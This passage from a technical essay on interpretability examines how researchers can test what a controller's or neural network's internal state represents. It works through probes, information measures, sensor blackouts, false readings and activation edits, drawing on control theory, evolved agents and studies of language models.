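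Without such knowledge, the engineer can add an independent test signal. Let *v* be a random number added to the action at each step, so that *y = g(u + v) + d*. Since *v(t)* is unrelated to both *u(t)* and *d(t)*, the covariance of *v* and *y* is *g Var(v)*, and dividing by *Var(v)* gives *g*. A small test signal is enough if the record is long enough. An engineer who instead fits *y* to the total action, *u + v*, needs a much larger test signal. With a variance of 1 the estimate is 0.03, and with a variance of 100 it is 0.73. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) likewise concludes that the bias is small when outside signals are strong compared with the internal disturbance.

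The test signal can also be a changing reference value, as in *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026), which requires the source of the reference to be independent of the noise. In a lecture, Pelckmans (2010) describes the *indirect approach*, in which the engineer measures how the whole loop responds to an outside signal, then uses knowledge of the controller to work out the plant. Independent signals are just as useful in interpretability research, where the researcher usually has the opposite problem of knowing the simulator's rules but not how the controller works.

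Varying the reference separates the two designs that the probe could not distinguish. If *r* drifts independently, with the same statistics as the disturbance, the running controller's action must follow *r − d*, so its *R²* for the disturbance falls from 0.97 to about 0.49. In the controller that stores an estimate, the stored number still follows *d* alone, and its *R²* stays at 0.97. This is a good reason to describe the running controller's *u* as the push that regulation requires, which mirrored the disturbance earlier because the reference was constant. Saying that *u* represents "the push required" would be a claim about the action rather than the outside world.

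### Controls for probing a regulator

The usual comparison with an untrained network has to change when the network's actions affect its own input. An untrained controller running its own loop will probably fail to regulate, so the disturbance will show up directly in its sensor, and this alone might make its activations score higher than the trained network's. It is fairer to record the trained network's sensor readings and feed them to the untrained one. Suppose an untrained unit happens to add up the trained controller's readings while losing 10 percent of its total per step. It reaches an *R²* of 0.10 for the disturbance. If it loses only 1 percent per step, it reaches 0.49, which is well above zero but still much lower than the trained controller's 0.97.

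A probe on the sensor input alone shows how much can be decoded without the controller's internal state. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) counts a world model as learned only if no function of the same simple kind as the probe can recover it from the raw input. In a feedback loop, the researcher also has to decide how much past input to include. A linear probe on the running controller's latest reading has an *R²* of only 0.015 for the disturbance. With the last 100 readings it reaches 0.34, and with the last 1,000 it reaches 0.83. With every reading since a known starting point it is perfect, because *u* is then minus half the sum of past readings. By this comparison, *u* is useful because it compresses a very long record into a single number. Comparing scores cannot show exactly what the state adds to the sensor readings,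 which requires a measure that takes those readings into account directly.

Researchers should generate some of the disturbances themselves. In a simulator, they can add a known random disturbance to the existing one and check whether the activations respond to the added one. After an added step of 1, the running controller's *u* falls 0.50 below its earlier course, then 0.75 and 0.875 below it, approaching 1. Such a response shows that the disturbance affects the state, which a correlation alone does not. It also rules out that the state merely tracks something that usually accompanies the disturbance, such as a particular stretch of road. The added signals should include both sudden jumps and slow drift, and the reference value should vary too.

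Time is a likely confound if all the runs follow a similar course. For example, if the wind always rises halfway through, a probe can predict it from any activation that reveals how long the run has lasted. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and states from early positions in the chain succeed more often. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this second control in all 50 cases at the layers studied in the main text, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and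 1 is perfect. The equivalent control for a regulator would shuffle the disturbances between runs at the same time step.

Finally, researchers should test the probe on past and future values of the target at several time lags. The running controller's *u* matches the previous step's disturbance (*R²* = 0.993) better than the current one (*R²* = 0.974), as expected of a state built from past readings. It also has an *R²* of 0.80 for the disturbance ten steps ahead, but the disturbance changes so slowly that any state matching its present value equally well would score at least about as high. To show prediction, *u* would have to match a part of the future disturbance that cannot be inferred from the present value.

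## Does the internal state hold anything the sensors do not currently supply?

The difference in score between a probe trained on a network's activations and one trained on its sensor readings does not reliably measure what the activations add. The activations may repeat information in the readings, or the two may be informative only in combination. Researchers who evolve small simulated agents use a measure that allows for both possibilities. A more direct approach is to cut off the sensors, or replace their readings with false ones, and observe what happens to the internal state.

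### Information beyond the current reading

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, count an internal state as representing the environment only to the extent that it holds information the sensors lack. Their measure is

*R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | M, S)*

where *E* is the state of the environment, *M* is the agent's internal state and *S* is its current sensor reading. The first term is the uncertainty about the environment that remains for someone who knows the reading. The second is what remains for someone who knows the internal state as well. *R* is the difference, in bits, and has nothing to do with a probe's *R²*.

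The measure *R* is meant to exclude devices like digital cameras. A camera's chip holds a detailed record of the scene, and a probe could decode almost anything visible from it. But the sensor input fully determines the record, so the record adds no information beyond the input, and *R* is zero. *R* is also zero for any controller whose state is a fixed function of its current sensor reading, however well it regulates.

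The one-bit thermostat described earlier also scores zero for temperature. Its bit carries half a bit of information about the temperature, but an exact thermometer reading makes that half bit redundant.

### The running controller's score

Before scoring the running controller, we add random noise *n*, with a variance of 1, to its sensor. Without the noise, anyone who knew *u* and had an exact reading of *y* could calculate the disturbance exactly, since *y = u + d*. Because the disturbance is a continuous variable, *R* would then be infinite. With the noise added, the controller receives *s = y + n* and lowers its action by half of *s*.

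If the kicks and the noise follow normal distributions, the measure becomes

*R = ½ log₂ [ Var(d | s) / Var(d | u, s) ]*

The noise leaves *Var(d)* at 50.251 and *Cov(y, d)* at 0.995. It reaches *y* through the action, multiplied by 0.5, so it adds 0.25 to the equation for the variance of *y*:

*Var(y) = 0.25 Var(y) − 0.01 Cov(y, d) + 0.0001 Var(d) + 1 + 0.25*, which gives *Var(y)* = 1.660.

The reading therefore has a variance of 2.660. Someone who knows only the reading is left with

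*Var(d | s)* = 50.251 − 0.995² / 2.660 = 49.88

which is almost the whole variance of the disturbance. For the action, *Var(u)* is 49.921 and *Cov(u, d)* is −49.256, so

*Var(d | u)* = 50.251 − 49.256² / 49.921 = 1.651

Once *u* is known, the reading amounts to a measurement of *d* with a noise variance of 1. Combining the two sources gives

*1 / Var(d | u, s)* = 1/1.651 + 1/1 = 1.606, so *Var(d | u, s)* = 0.62.

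*R* is then ½ log₂(49.88/0.62), or about 3.2 bits. Knowing both *u* and the reading, rather than the reading alone, cuts the typical error in estimating the disturbance from about 7.1 to 0.8.

The score for the regulated variable is almost zero, as it was with the probe. Given the reading alone, *y* has a variance of 0.624, and also knowing *u* reduces this to 0.623, so *R* is about 0.001 bits.

### Evolving networks to catch blocks

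Marstaller and his co-authors tested their measure on simulated agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent sat on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid. One block at a time fell diagonally for 20 steps, and at each step the agent could move one square left or right or stay still. It had four upward-pointing sensors, with a two-square blind spot in the middle. Only three of the eight patterns the sensors could produce identified the block's size, so the agent had to move and compare readings from different moments.

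Each agent's controller had four sensor nodes, two movement nodes and ten hidden nodes. Some controllers were artificial neural networks, which combine weighted sums of continuous values. Others were Markov networks, whose nodes are either on or off and interact through logic gates. In each run, a population of 100 controllers evolved for 10,000 generations, and better performers left more mutated copies. Marstaller and colleagues carried out 200 runs for each type and scored every controller on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction.

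To calculate *R*, they described the environment with four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the agent's left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving.

| | Markov networks | Artificial neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a perfect score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best score out of 80 | 80 | 77 |
| Correlation of *R* with performance | 0.55 | −0.10 |
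| How well sensors predicted the next movement, over evolution | Rose, then fell | Rose slightly |

The correlations are calculated across the 200 runs at the end of evolution. The correlation for the neural networks is small enough that it could be due to chance. On average, *R* rose over the generations in both types of network but reached a higher level in the Markov networks.

The neural networks may have relied less on stored information. Marstaller and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, suggesting that memories are harder to form with weighted sums than with arbitrary logic. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since the neural networks' movements stayed more predictable from their sensors. These networks can't have used the current sensor reading alone, because the task is impossible without memory, according to the paper. However, an agent's position relative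 to the block also depends on its past movements, so some of the memory could have been in that position rather than in the network.

The way the researchers measured *R* could also explain the split. The neural networks' hidden units take values between −1 and 1, and the calculation kept only their signs. Marstaller and colleagues argue that this introduces no bias because the corrections for rounding cancel out. Their argument holds when the rounding is very fine, but keeping only the sign is the coarsest rounding possible. If we do the same to the running controller's *u*, its score falls from 3.2 bits to about 0.9. Rounding can only remove information from the internal state, so the neural networks' scores are lower bounds. The loss may also have varied enough between runs to hide a correlation.

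Finer rounding would cause the opposite problem. A full test of one controller contains only 1,600 moments (80 trials of 20 steps). At high precision, nearly every moment could have its own pattern of hidden values, and a pattern that occurs only once identifies everything about its moment. *R* would then approach its maximum regardless of how the network used those values. A score for a continuous network therefore means little unless the precision is stated, and ideally that precision should match the smallest differences the rest of the network can distinguish.

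### Later results from the same group

Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, repeated the task in a slightly different world with 400 runs per type of network. In this version, 154 Markov networks made no mistakes, as did 130 simple recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs, and 64 LSTMs, a recurrent design with extra machinery for retaining information. The earlier failure of artificial neural networks to master the task was therefore not a general limitation.

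In the Markov networks, individual nodes tended to hold specific facts about the block, while the recurrent networks spread each fact over most of their nodes. The LSTMs were in between. A probe on a single node could therefore find the block's direction in one network that played perfectly and miss most of it in another. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) also addresses the problem of information divided among nodes.

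Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, found that populations selected for *R* as well as performance learned to catch blocks faster and reached higher average scores. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, confirmed the benefit with 800 runs, but attributed it to the dynamics of evolution rather than to differences in the structure of the resulting networks. The benefit is therefore weaker evidence that *R* measures something the finished networks depend on.

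### What a positive score leaves open

Any memory gives a score above zero. A camera with yesterday's photograph on its memory card holds information about the room that today's image may lack, so the test excludes the camera only at the moment it takes the picture. The memory can be very short. Suppose a controller sets each push to −0.5 times its latest noisy reading and holds the push while the next reading comes in. *R* is zero if we pair the push with the reading that set it, but about 1 bit if we pair it with the next reading, because knowing the push then reduces the variance of the disturbance from 3.11 to 0.80.

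Conditioning on more of the sensor record removes this effect, but conditioning on all of it reduces *R* to zero, because the running controller's starting point and past readings together determine its state. *R* therefore measures what a system has retained from the part of the record that the researcher does not condition on.

*R* can also be high when the state alone carries no information about the variable. A controller that pushes at random, with a variance of 50, and records its current push regulates nothing, and its record is unrelated to the disturbance. But subtracting the push from the reading reveals the disturbance, so *R* is about 2.3 bits. Similarly, about 0.7 of the running controller's 3.2 bits appear only when we combine *u* with the reading. Hintze and colleagues report that the information shared by environment, state and sensors is mostly negative, so the state in their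 networks is also more informative when we know the reading.

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, objects that the experimenter chooses the environmental variables, so information about them is meaningful to the investigator but may mean nothing to the agent. The choice also affects the score. The thermostat's bit scores zero for the temperature but half a bit for whether the temperature is about to rise or fall, because at 20 degrees only the bit indicates which will happen. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their four facts reflect their own views about what matters. One of the four, whether any sensor was active, could by definition add nothing to *R* because the sensors determine it. The choice is less arbitrary if a researcher first uses disturbances to find out what the network regulates, then scores both that variable and the disturbances to it.

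Albantakis also points out that *R* doesn't show whether the information affects what the agent does. Schossau and colleagues likewise note that an agent might represent an approaching threat and not respond, or do very well by reacting to its sensors alone. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is a useful precaution, because *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* found that a related measure, the amount of information a system's present carries about its future, was about as high in random networks as in trained ones.

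Even a high and well-chosen score does not reveal an offline model. With the noisy sensor, the best possible controller follows the rule

*u(t+1) = 0.99 (u(t) − 0.616 s(t))*

This controller has an offline model and the running controller does not, yet both score 3.16 bits.

### Cutting off the sensors

Schossau and his co-authors describe *R* as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed", but they calculate it from records made while the sensors are working. An experimenter can instead turn off the sensors and test whether the agent's internal state still tracks the variable.

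Suppose we train a probe on the two controllers during normal operation and then hold their sensor readings at zero. The running controller's push then stays fixed, while the best controller's fades by 1 percent per step. If we keep using −*u* to estimate the disturbance, the typical errors are as follows.

| Steps without the sensor | Running controller | Best controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
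| 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 6.6 |

After 10 steps, the controllers are almost impossible to tell apart. The disturbance has kept 90 percent of its value on average, so a number that doesn't change is still a good estimate, and a fading trace would be too. After 100 steps, the running controller's number is a worse estimate than always guessing zero, which has a typical error of 7.1.

The blackout therefore has to last long enough for the variable to change in a way that a frozen or fading trace would not match. In a simulator, one could set the disturbance to 20 before each of 100 blackouts and average the results. After 100 steps, the disturbance would average about 7. The best controller's push would also have shrunk to about 7, while the running controller's push would still be about 20.

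The result depends on how one scores the probe and disconnects the sensor. A new probe trained on data from the blackout would hide the difference between the controllers, because it could learn to multiply the frozen value by 0.37. Freezing the sensor at its last value also differs from setting it to zero. If the last reading was 0.4, the running controller would keep lowering its push by 0.2 at every step and be off by 20 after 100 steps.

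Mehta and Schaal (2002), in *Forward models in visuomotor control*, ran blackout tests on people balancing a pole, which falls if nobody corrects it. *Interacting Learning Processes during Skill Acquisition* reports that hiding the pole for 450 to 550 milliseconds made no significant difference to the actions of trained subjects. Mehta and Schaal compared several explanations, including control from a store of recent readings and control that ignores the delay in vision. Their results ruled out most of these and supported a forward model, an internal process that predicts the effects of one's actions. They also warned about pitfalls in the search for such models. The blackout was short, and finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the subjects' actions matched the pole's unseen movements.

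Ariff, Donchin and colleagues (2002), in *A Real-Time State Predictor in Motor Control*, recorded people's eye movements as they tracked their own unseen hand, using gaze as a readout of where the brain placed the hand. But people can still feel where a hidden hand is. McKenna, Jayet Bray and colleagues (2017), in *The absence or temporal offset of visual feedback does not influence adaptation*, found that people adapted to new movement dynamics equally well when visual feedback was missing or late, so other senses can evidently make up for much of the missing vision. The same problem arises in zebrafish. *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon* recorded cells that signal the fish's position, including during a change from light to darkness, and the results suggested that these cells combine several kinds of sensory information.

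A researcher can cut every input to an artificial agent at once. Hintze and colleagues used a milder test, in which they replaced each sensor reading with a random one at a chosen probability. As the noise increased, the Markov networks lost the least performance, followed by the LSTMs and then the simple recurrent networks. They link this robustness to less spread-out information, but the three types of network also differ in many other ways.

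If *R* measured the information a network holds beyond what its sensors currently supply, selecting for *R* should help when the sensors become unreliable. Kirkpatrick reports a general tendency in that direction. However, in a direct comparison of 800 runs at several levels of sensor noise, networks selected for *R* did not differ significantly from the others.

### Feeding in false readings

Harding and other philosophers hold that something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. An experimenter can test this by feeding in a false reading and checking whether the system's behaviour suits the false value instead of the true one.

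*BonZeb* describes an experiment of this kind with 16 zebrafish. Each fish had its head held still and swam in response to a moving pattern, which a computer moved whenever the fish beat its tail. The fish adjusted their swimming to the false feedback, swimming more often and for longer when the computer showed half the normal effect of swimming, and less when it showed one and a half times the normal effect.

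This result doesn't require a stored estimate. If the running controller's pushes had only half their usual effect, it would keep adjusting until it pushed twice as hard, ending at −8 against a constant disturbance of 4. *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control* distinguishes immediate feedback of this kind from learning a new relation between actions and their effects, which is possible only if the change lasts.

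A more informative test combines a false reading with a blackout. Suppose we add 10 to a single reading and then hold the sensor at zero. The running controller lowers its push by an extra 5 and keeps that error after the false reading has gone. A controller that responds only to its latest reading also reacts to the false reading, but its push returns to zero at the next step.

Even this error could be a wrong push instead of a wrong estimate. For a clearer test, the researcher could show the driving network a few images in which the car slides left at half a metre per second, although it is really going straight, and then blank the camera. If the network has stored an estimate of sideways speed, it should keep steering right for a while, and about twice as hard if the false speed was one metre per second. Steering that matched the false speed in several manoeuvres would be good evidence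 that the network had stored a speed and not just a steering command.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) sets the stricter condition that the mistake must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. If we restore the running controller's sensor, the controller's extra push of 5 shrinks to 2.5 and then 1.25. Although one could call this correcting a mistake, the controller responds in exactly the same way to a real jump in the disturbance. Wu's condition seems to require a system that can treat the two cases differently, for instance by giving less weight to a sensor that has recently been wrong.

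### Delaying the input

Delays cause problems for a controller that only reacts, because it keeps correcting errors that its earlier actions have already dealt with. The running controller remains stable with an extra delay of two steps, although it overshoots. With an extra delay of three steps, its corrections make *y* oscillate with growing amplitude.

A controller can cope with delayed readings by remembering its recent actions. When a reading arrives three steps late, the controller can subtract it from the action that was in force when the reading was taken. The result is the push that would have cancelled the disturbance at that time. This works perfectly if the disturbance is constant. A controller can also cope by reacting less strongly. If the controller in the running example corrected a fifth of each error instead of half, it would remain stable with the three-step delay without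 recording its actions. A controller that succeeds despite a delay therefore may or may not keep a record of its actions.

The same ambiguity arises in research on human balance. *Age-related impairments and influence of visual feedback when learning to stand* found that young and older people could learn to stay upright for prolonged periods of less than a minute despite long artificial delays, with or without vision. They might have learned either to predict the effects of their movements or to respond differently to late information. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* notes that neuroscientists often assume internal prediction, and compares such prediction with control that acts directly on delayed information.

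Removing the delay without warning can distinguish the two remedies. The weaker controller would then do better than before, and its error would shrink by a fifth at every step. The controller that remembers its actions would keep subtracting each reading from the action from three steps earlier, although the reading now reflects the current action. Its errors would change sign and grow by about 38 percent per step, because its behaviour depends on an assumption about the delay that is no longer true.

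## What does changing the internal state reveal?

Blackouts, false readings and delays affect a network's internal state only through its sensors. A researcher who can edit the activations can change the state directly and see whether the network's behaviour changes with it, which a probe score cannot show. Feedback complicates the result because once an edit changes the network's behaviour, its sensors detect the change and the network starts to correct it.

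### Removing, adding and swapping

Removing information tests whether behaviour depends on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed using the probe itself for this. If *w* is the direction that a linear probe has found, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

*h′ = h − (w · h) w*

which has nothing left along *w*. The rest of the network then runs on *h′*, and the researcher measures how much its output changes. Other directions may still carry the same property, so the procedure trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes that direction too, and continues until linear probes fail. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repetition with a single formula. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, recounts that the amnesic probing study also removed an equal number of random directions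 as a control. It found that how well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

Barez and colleagues point out that the method assumes erasure removes one property and nothing else. The running controller breaks this assumption because it has only one number, *u*. Erasing the disturbance from *u* sets *u* to its average, zero, which also removes the action. If we do this at every step, regulation stops. The controller needs *u* whether *u* is an estimate or a push, so we can't tell from this which one it is.

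Suppose a researcher adds a "wind from the left" direction to the driving network's activations and the car steers left. This shows that the direction can influence the steering, but the network may not use it in normal driving. The direction also may not represent wind, since one that simply turned the wheel would have the same effect.

Activation patching, also called an *interchange intervention*, copies part of the state from a source run into a base run. Barez and colleagues note that patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removing the information tests whether it is necessary.

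*Causal abstraction* uses such swaps to test a specific hypothesis. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, pairs each of its variables with part of the network, and makes the same swap in both. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher proposes the algorithm and then looks for its place in the network.

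A swap can separate the two controllers that a probe could not distinguish while the target was fixed. The running controller stores its action, while the other stores an estimate *e* of the disturbance and sets its action to *r − e*. Suppose the proposed algorithm is "action = target − estimated disturbance". In the source run the target is 0 and the disturbance is 4, in the base run the target is 3 and the disturbance is 0, and both runs have settled. If we copy the estimated disturbance from the source run into the base run, the algorithm predicts an action of 3 − 4 = −1. The controller with the estimate stores 4 in the source run, and copying it gives −1, as predicted. The running controller stores −4, and copying that gives −4. If the target had been 0 in both runs, both controllers would have produced −4, and the swap would not have separated them.

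In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which part of the activation to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns this from examples. The method adjusts a rotation of the activation space until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. It reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on tasks where no single set of units had to match a variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many coordinates to swap, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

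### How a feedback loop responds to an edit

Suppose the running controller is at rest, with no disturbance and *y* at its target of zero. The table shows how four edits of size 1 shift *y* over the first four steps and after that. In the last column, we hold the controller's sensor reading at zero, which opens the loop.

| Edit | Shift in *y*, loop closed | Shift in *y*, loop open |
|---|---|---|
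| Add 1 to *u* once | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, fading to 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, lasting |
| Add 1 to the outgoing action at every step, leaving the stored *u* alone | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, fading to 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, lasting |
| Add 1 to the stored *u* at every step | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, growing |
| Add 1 to the error signal at every step | 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.875, approaching −1 | 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5, falling |

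The single pulse fades because the controller corrects it like any other error. A researcher who looked only at long-run behaviour could therefore conclude that *u* does nothing, although it does all the regulating. Suppose *u* is cancelling a disturbance of 4 when the researcher sets *u* to zero. This adds 4 to *y*, then 2, then 1, and so on. Over a run of 1,000 steps, that raises the average squared error only from about 1.33 to 1.35.

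The bias on the error signal has a lasting effect because it works like a new target. A controller that reads every value as 1 too high will settle with *y* at −1, exactly as if someone had lowered the target by 1. A study that ranks the parts of a network by how much editing them changes its long-run behaviour will therefore rank the parts that carry the sensor reading or the target too high, and the memory that cancels the disturbance too low.

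The second edit in the table changes only the push as it leaves the controller. It changes nothing that could represent the disturbance, yet it shifts *y* exactly as the edit to *u* does, whether the loop is open or closed. The two edits have different effects once they end. By then the controller has moved *u* to −1 to cancel the added push, so *y* drops to −1 and has to recover.

A better controller can make an edit even harder to see. The best possible controller, which follows the rule *u(t+1) = 0.99 (u(t) − y(t))*, removes the whole pulse in one step, because the pulse raises both *u* and *y* by 1 and cancels in the subtraction. With the sensor reading held at zero, the same pulse fades by only 1 percent per step. This slow decay shows that the controller has an offline model, but it isn't visible when the loop is closed.

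### Matching the effect to the content

Whether an intervention has any effect is therefore weak evidence. Truong credits Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) with a stricter standard, under which an intervention should change one factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and be judged by whether its effect goes in the predicted direction. When the factor is a regulated variable or a disturbance to it, researchers can also predict the effect's size and timing.

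If −*u* represents the disturbance, adding 1 to *u* lowers the represented disturbance by 1, so the controller should push upward by exactly 1 more. With the sensors cut off, the extra push should last as long as the system predicts such a change in the disturbance would last. With the sensors working, it should disappear as fast as the system corrects a real prediction error of the same size. When cutting off the sensors of a trained network, it is better to replay readings from an unedited run than to feed in zeros, which the network may never have received before.

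The running controller passes all of this if we interpret it as predicting a constant disturbance. The edit to the outgoing action also passes, so the test needs situations in which changing an estimate has different effects from changing the action directly. One way to create such a situation is to change the target. Another is possible when the network uses the variable for several purposes. Suppose the driving network both countersteers and slows down when the car slides sideways. If a researcher changes its activations so that the probe for sideways speed reads half a metre per second higher, the network should steer and slow down as it would in a real slide of that speed. An edit that affected only the steering command would turn the wheel without slowing the car.

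### What a probe reads and what drives behaviour

Most recent experiments on language models score a single answer, so the model has no chance to correct an edit to its internal state. This makes them a cleaner test of whether the model uses the information a probe decodes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly with "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

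Tiwari and colleagues broke down the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. They then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

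| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting how strongly each feature fires | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9 percent of its length, compared with 5.7), so the size of the edit does not explain the difference. The probe's direction did affect the model's answers, since removing all of it flipped 18.1 percent of them. But these results show that the features most like the probe can't be assumed to be the ones the model used.

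The shared features may favour the word "True" as an answer rather than represent whether a statement is true. In a test on 800 statements, the model was instructed to judge each statement and then reverse its verdict. Removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that the removal withdraws evidence for "True". But if the model had been reversing its verdicts, losing evidence that a statement was true should have shifted it towards answering "True". The test doesn't settle which explanation is right because the model followed the instruction too loosely, answering "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before any edit.

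*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar edits gave opposite results in different models. The researchers computed the direction from the average image representation to the average text representation in models trained on both text and images. They then removed the activations' component along this direction while the models worked on text-only problems.

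In Chameleon-7B, removing one direction from the activations at an early layer cut accuracy on a spatial task about following directions by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on a logic task rose by 5.6. A probe on this direction also performed best at the layer where removing it did the most damage. Removal can hurt a model simply by taking away much of its activations, so Zhang and colleagues also tested removing random directions with the same energy. Over a block of early layers, removing the chosen direction lowered accuracy by 15.2 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task, and removing the random directions produced no such gap.

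BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. In the understanding pathway, a probe restricted to this kind of direction reached an accuracy of 0.73. Halving the component along that direction did not selectively hurt spatial tasks and, if anything, hurt logic tasks more. In the generation pathway, the same edit hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than logic tasks.

BAGEL may still use the spatial information in its understanding pathway. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions there instead of one, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and 32.3 points on the others. The information may be so mixed with everything else that no edit can isolate it. A null result can also come from a badly estimated direction. In Chameleon-30B, removal had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layer and strength. When the researchers re-estimated the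 direction, this time passing real images through the model's own image-processing steps, removal produced a gap of 33.2 points.

Putting the removed component back at the next layer of Chameleon-7B recovered 8.0 points of accuracy. Adding a constant offset at every position in the text gave no reliable improvement, probably because a constant carries no information about the specific problem.

### Edits that have to launch a whole trajectory

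In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with an internal state of 192 numbers to predict how two discs move and collide in a flat arena. They then tested whether a single edit to this state could make the network predict the future that would follow if one disc had a different velocity. The network had to predict the 12 steps after the edit without any observations, so the test covered how the edit's effect developed over time.

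To construct the edits, they showed the network 1,024 pairs of situations, each pair differing only in one component of one disc's velocity. They recorded how the network's internal state differed within each pair and extracted the main directions of these differences. A linear formula then used the discs' current motion and the requested change to calculate how far to move the state along each direction. The formula did not use the state that the network would have reached by observing the changed velocity.

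Edits along four directions worked, while edits along only one or two failed. Liu and Chen then repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained networks. Two passed on trajectories with and without collisions, but the third failed on those without. Random edits of the same size did not produce the intended future in any of them, and controls that aimed the edit at the wrong disc or the wrong moment gave the expected results. The same four directions and formula also changed both velocity components of a disc at once, with a success rate of about 90 percent, although the formula had been fitted only to single changes.

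Without such controls, the attempt to edit position would have looked like a success. The predicted trajectories met the basic standard of accuracy after this edit, but they also met it after a random edit and after no edit at all.

Liu and Chen don't claim that the four directions store velocity. Within one step, nearly all of the edit's influence had spread to the rest of the internal state. The network also took no actions, so there was no feedback loop. For a regulator, the same edit would need a further test with the sensors working, to check that the network corrects the false velocity as quickly as it would correct a real unexpected change.

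### Edits that work by an unused route

An edit can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. For example, suppose a network's state consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first, *a*, follows some property of the input, but nothing downstream reads it. The output depends on *b*, but *b* is zero on every normal input. If the state is (0, 0) in the base run and (2, 0) in the source run, copying the whole state from the source run into the base run does not change the output.

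Now suppose the researcher copies only the component along the diagonal, the direction in which *a* and *b* increase equally. The source state's component along that diagonal is (1, 1), so the edited state becomes (1, 1). This raises *b* to 1, and the output changes as if the network had already been using the property. A method that searches for directions with a large effect will tend to find such diagonals.

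Makelov and colleagues conclude only that swapping parts of a state needs further evidence, not that it is useless. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its edits.

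Checking the size of the effect helps here. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) use the effect of copying the whole state as a reference, because copying the whole state involves no training. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. In the example with *a* and *b*, copying along the diagonal moves the output by 1 and copying along the perpendicular direction moves it by −1, which adds up to the whole-state effect of zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if copying the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

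Intervening on a learned direction often changes a model's output more than replacing the entire input does. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned by distributed alignment search changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the entire input did. That effect is too large to pass the size test, even if its sign is right. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

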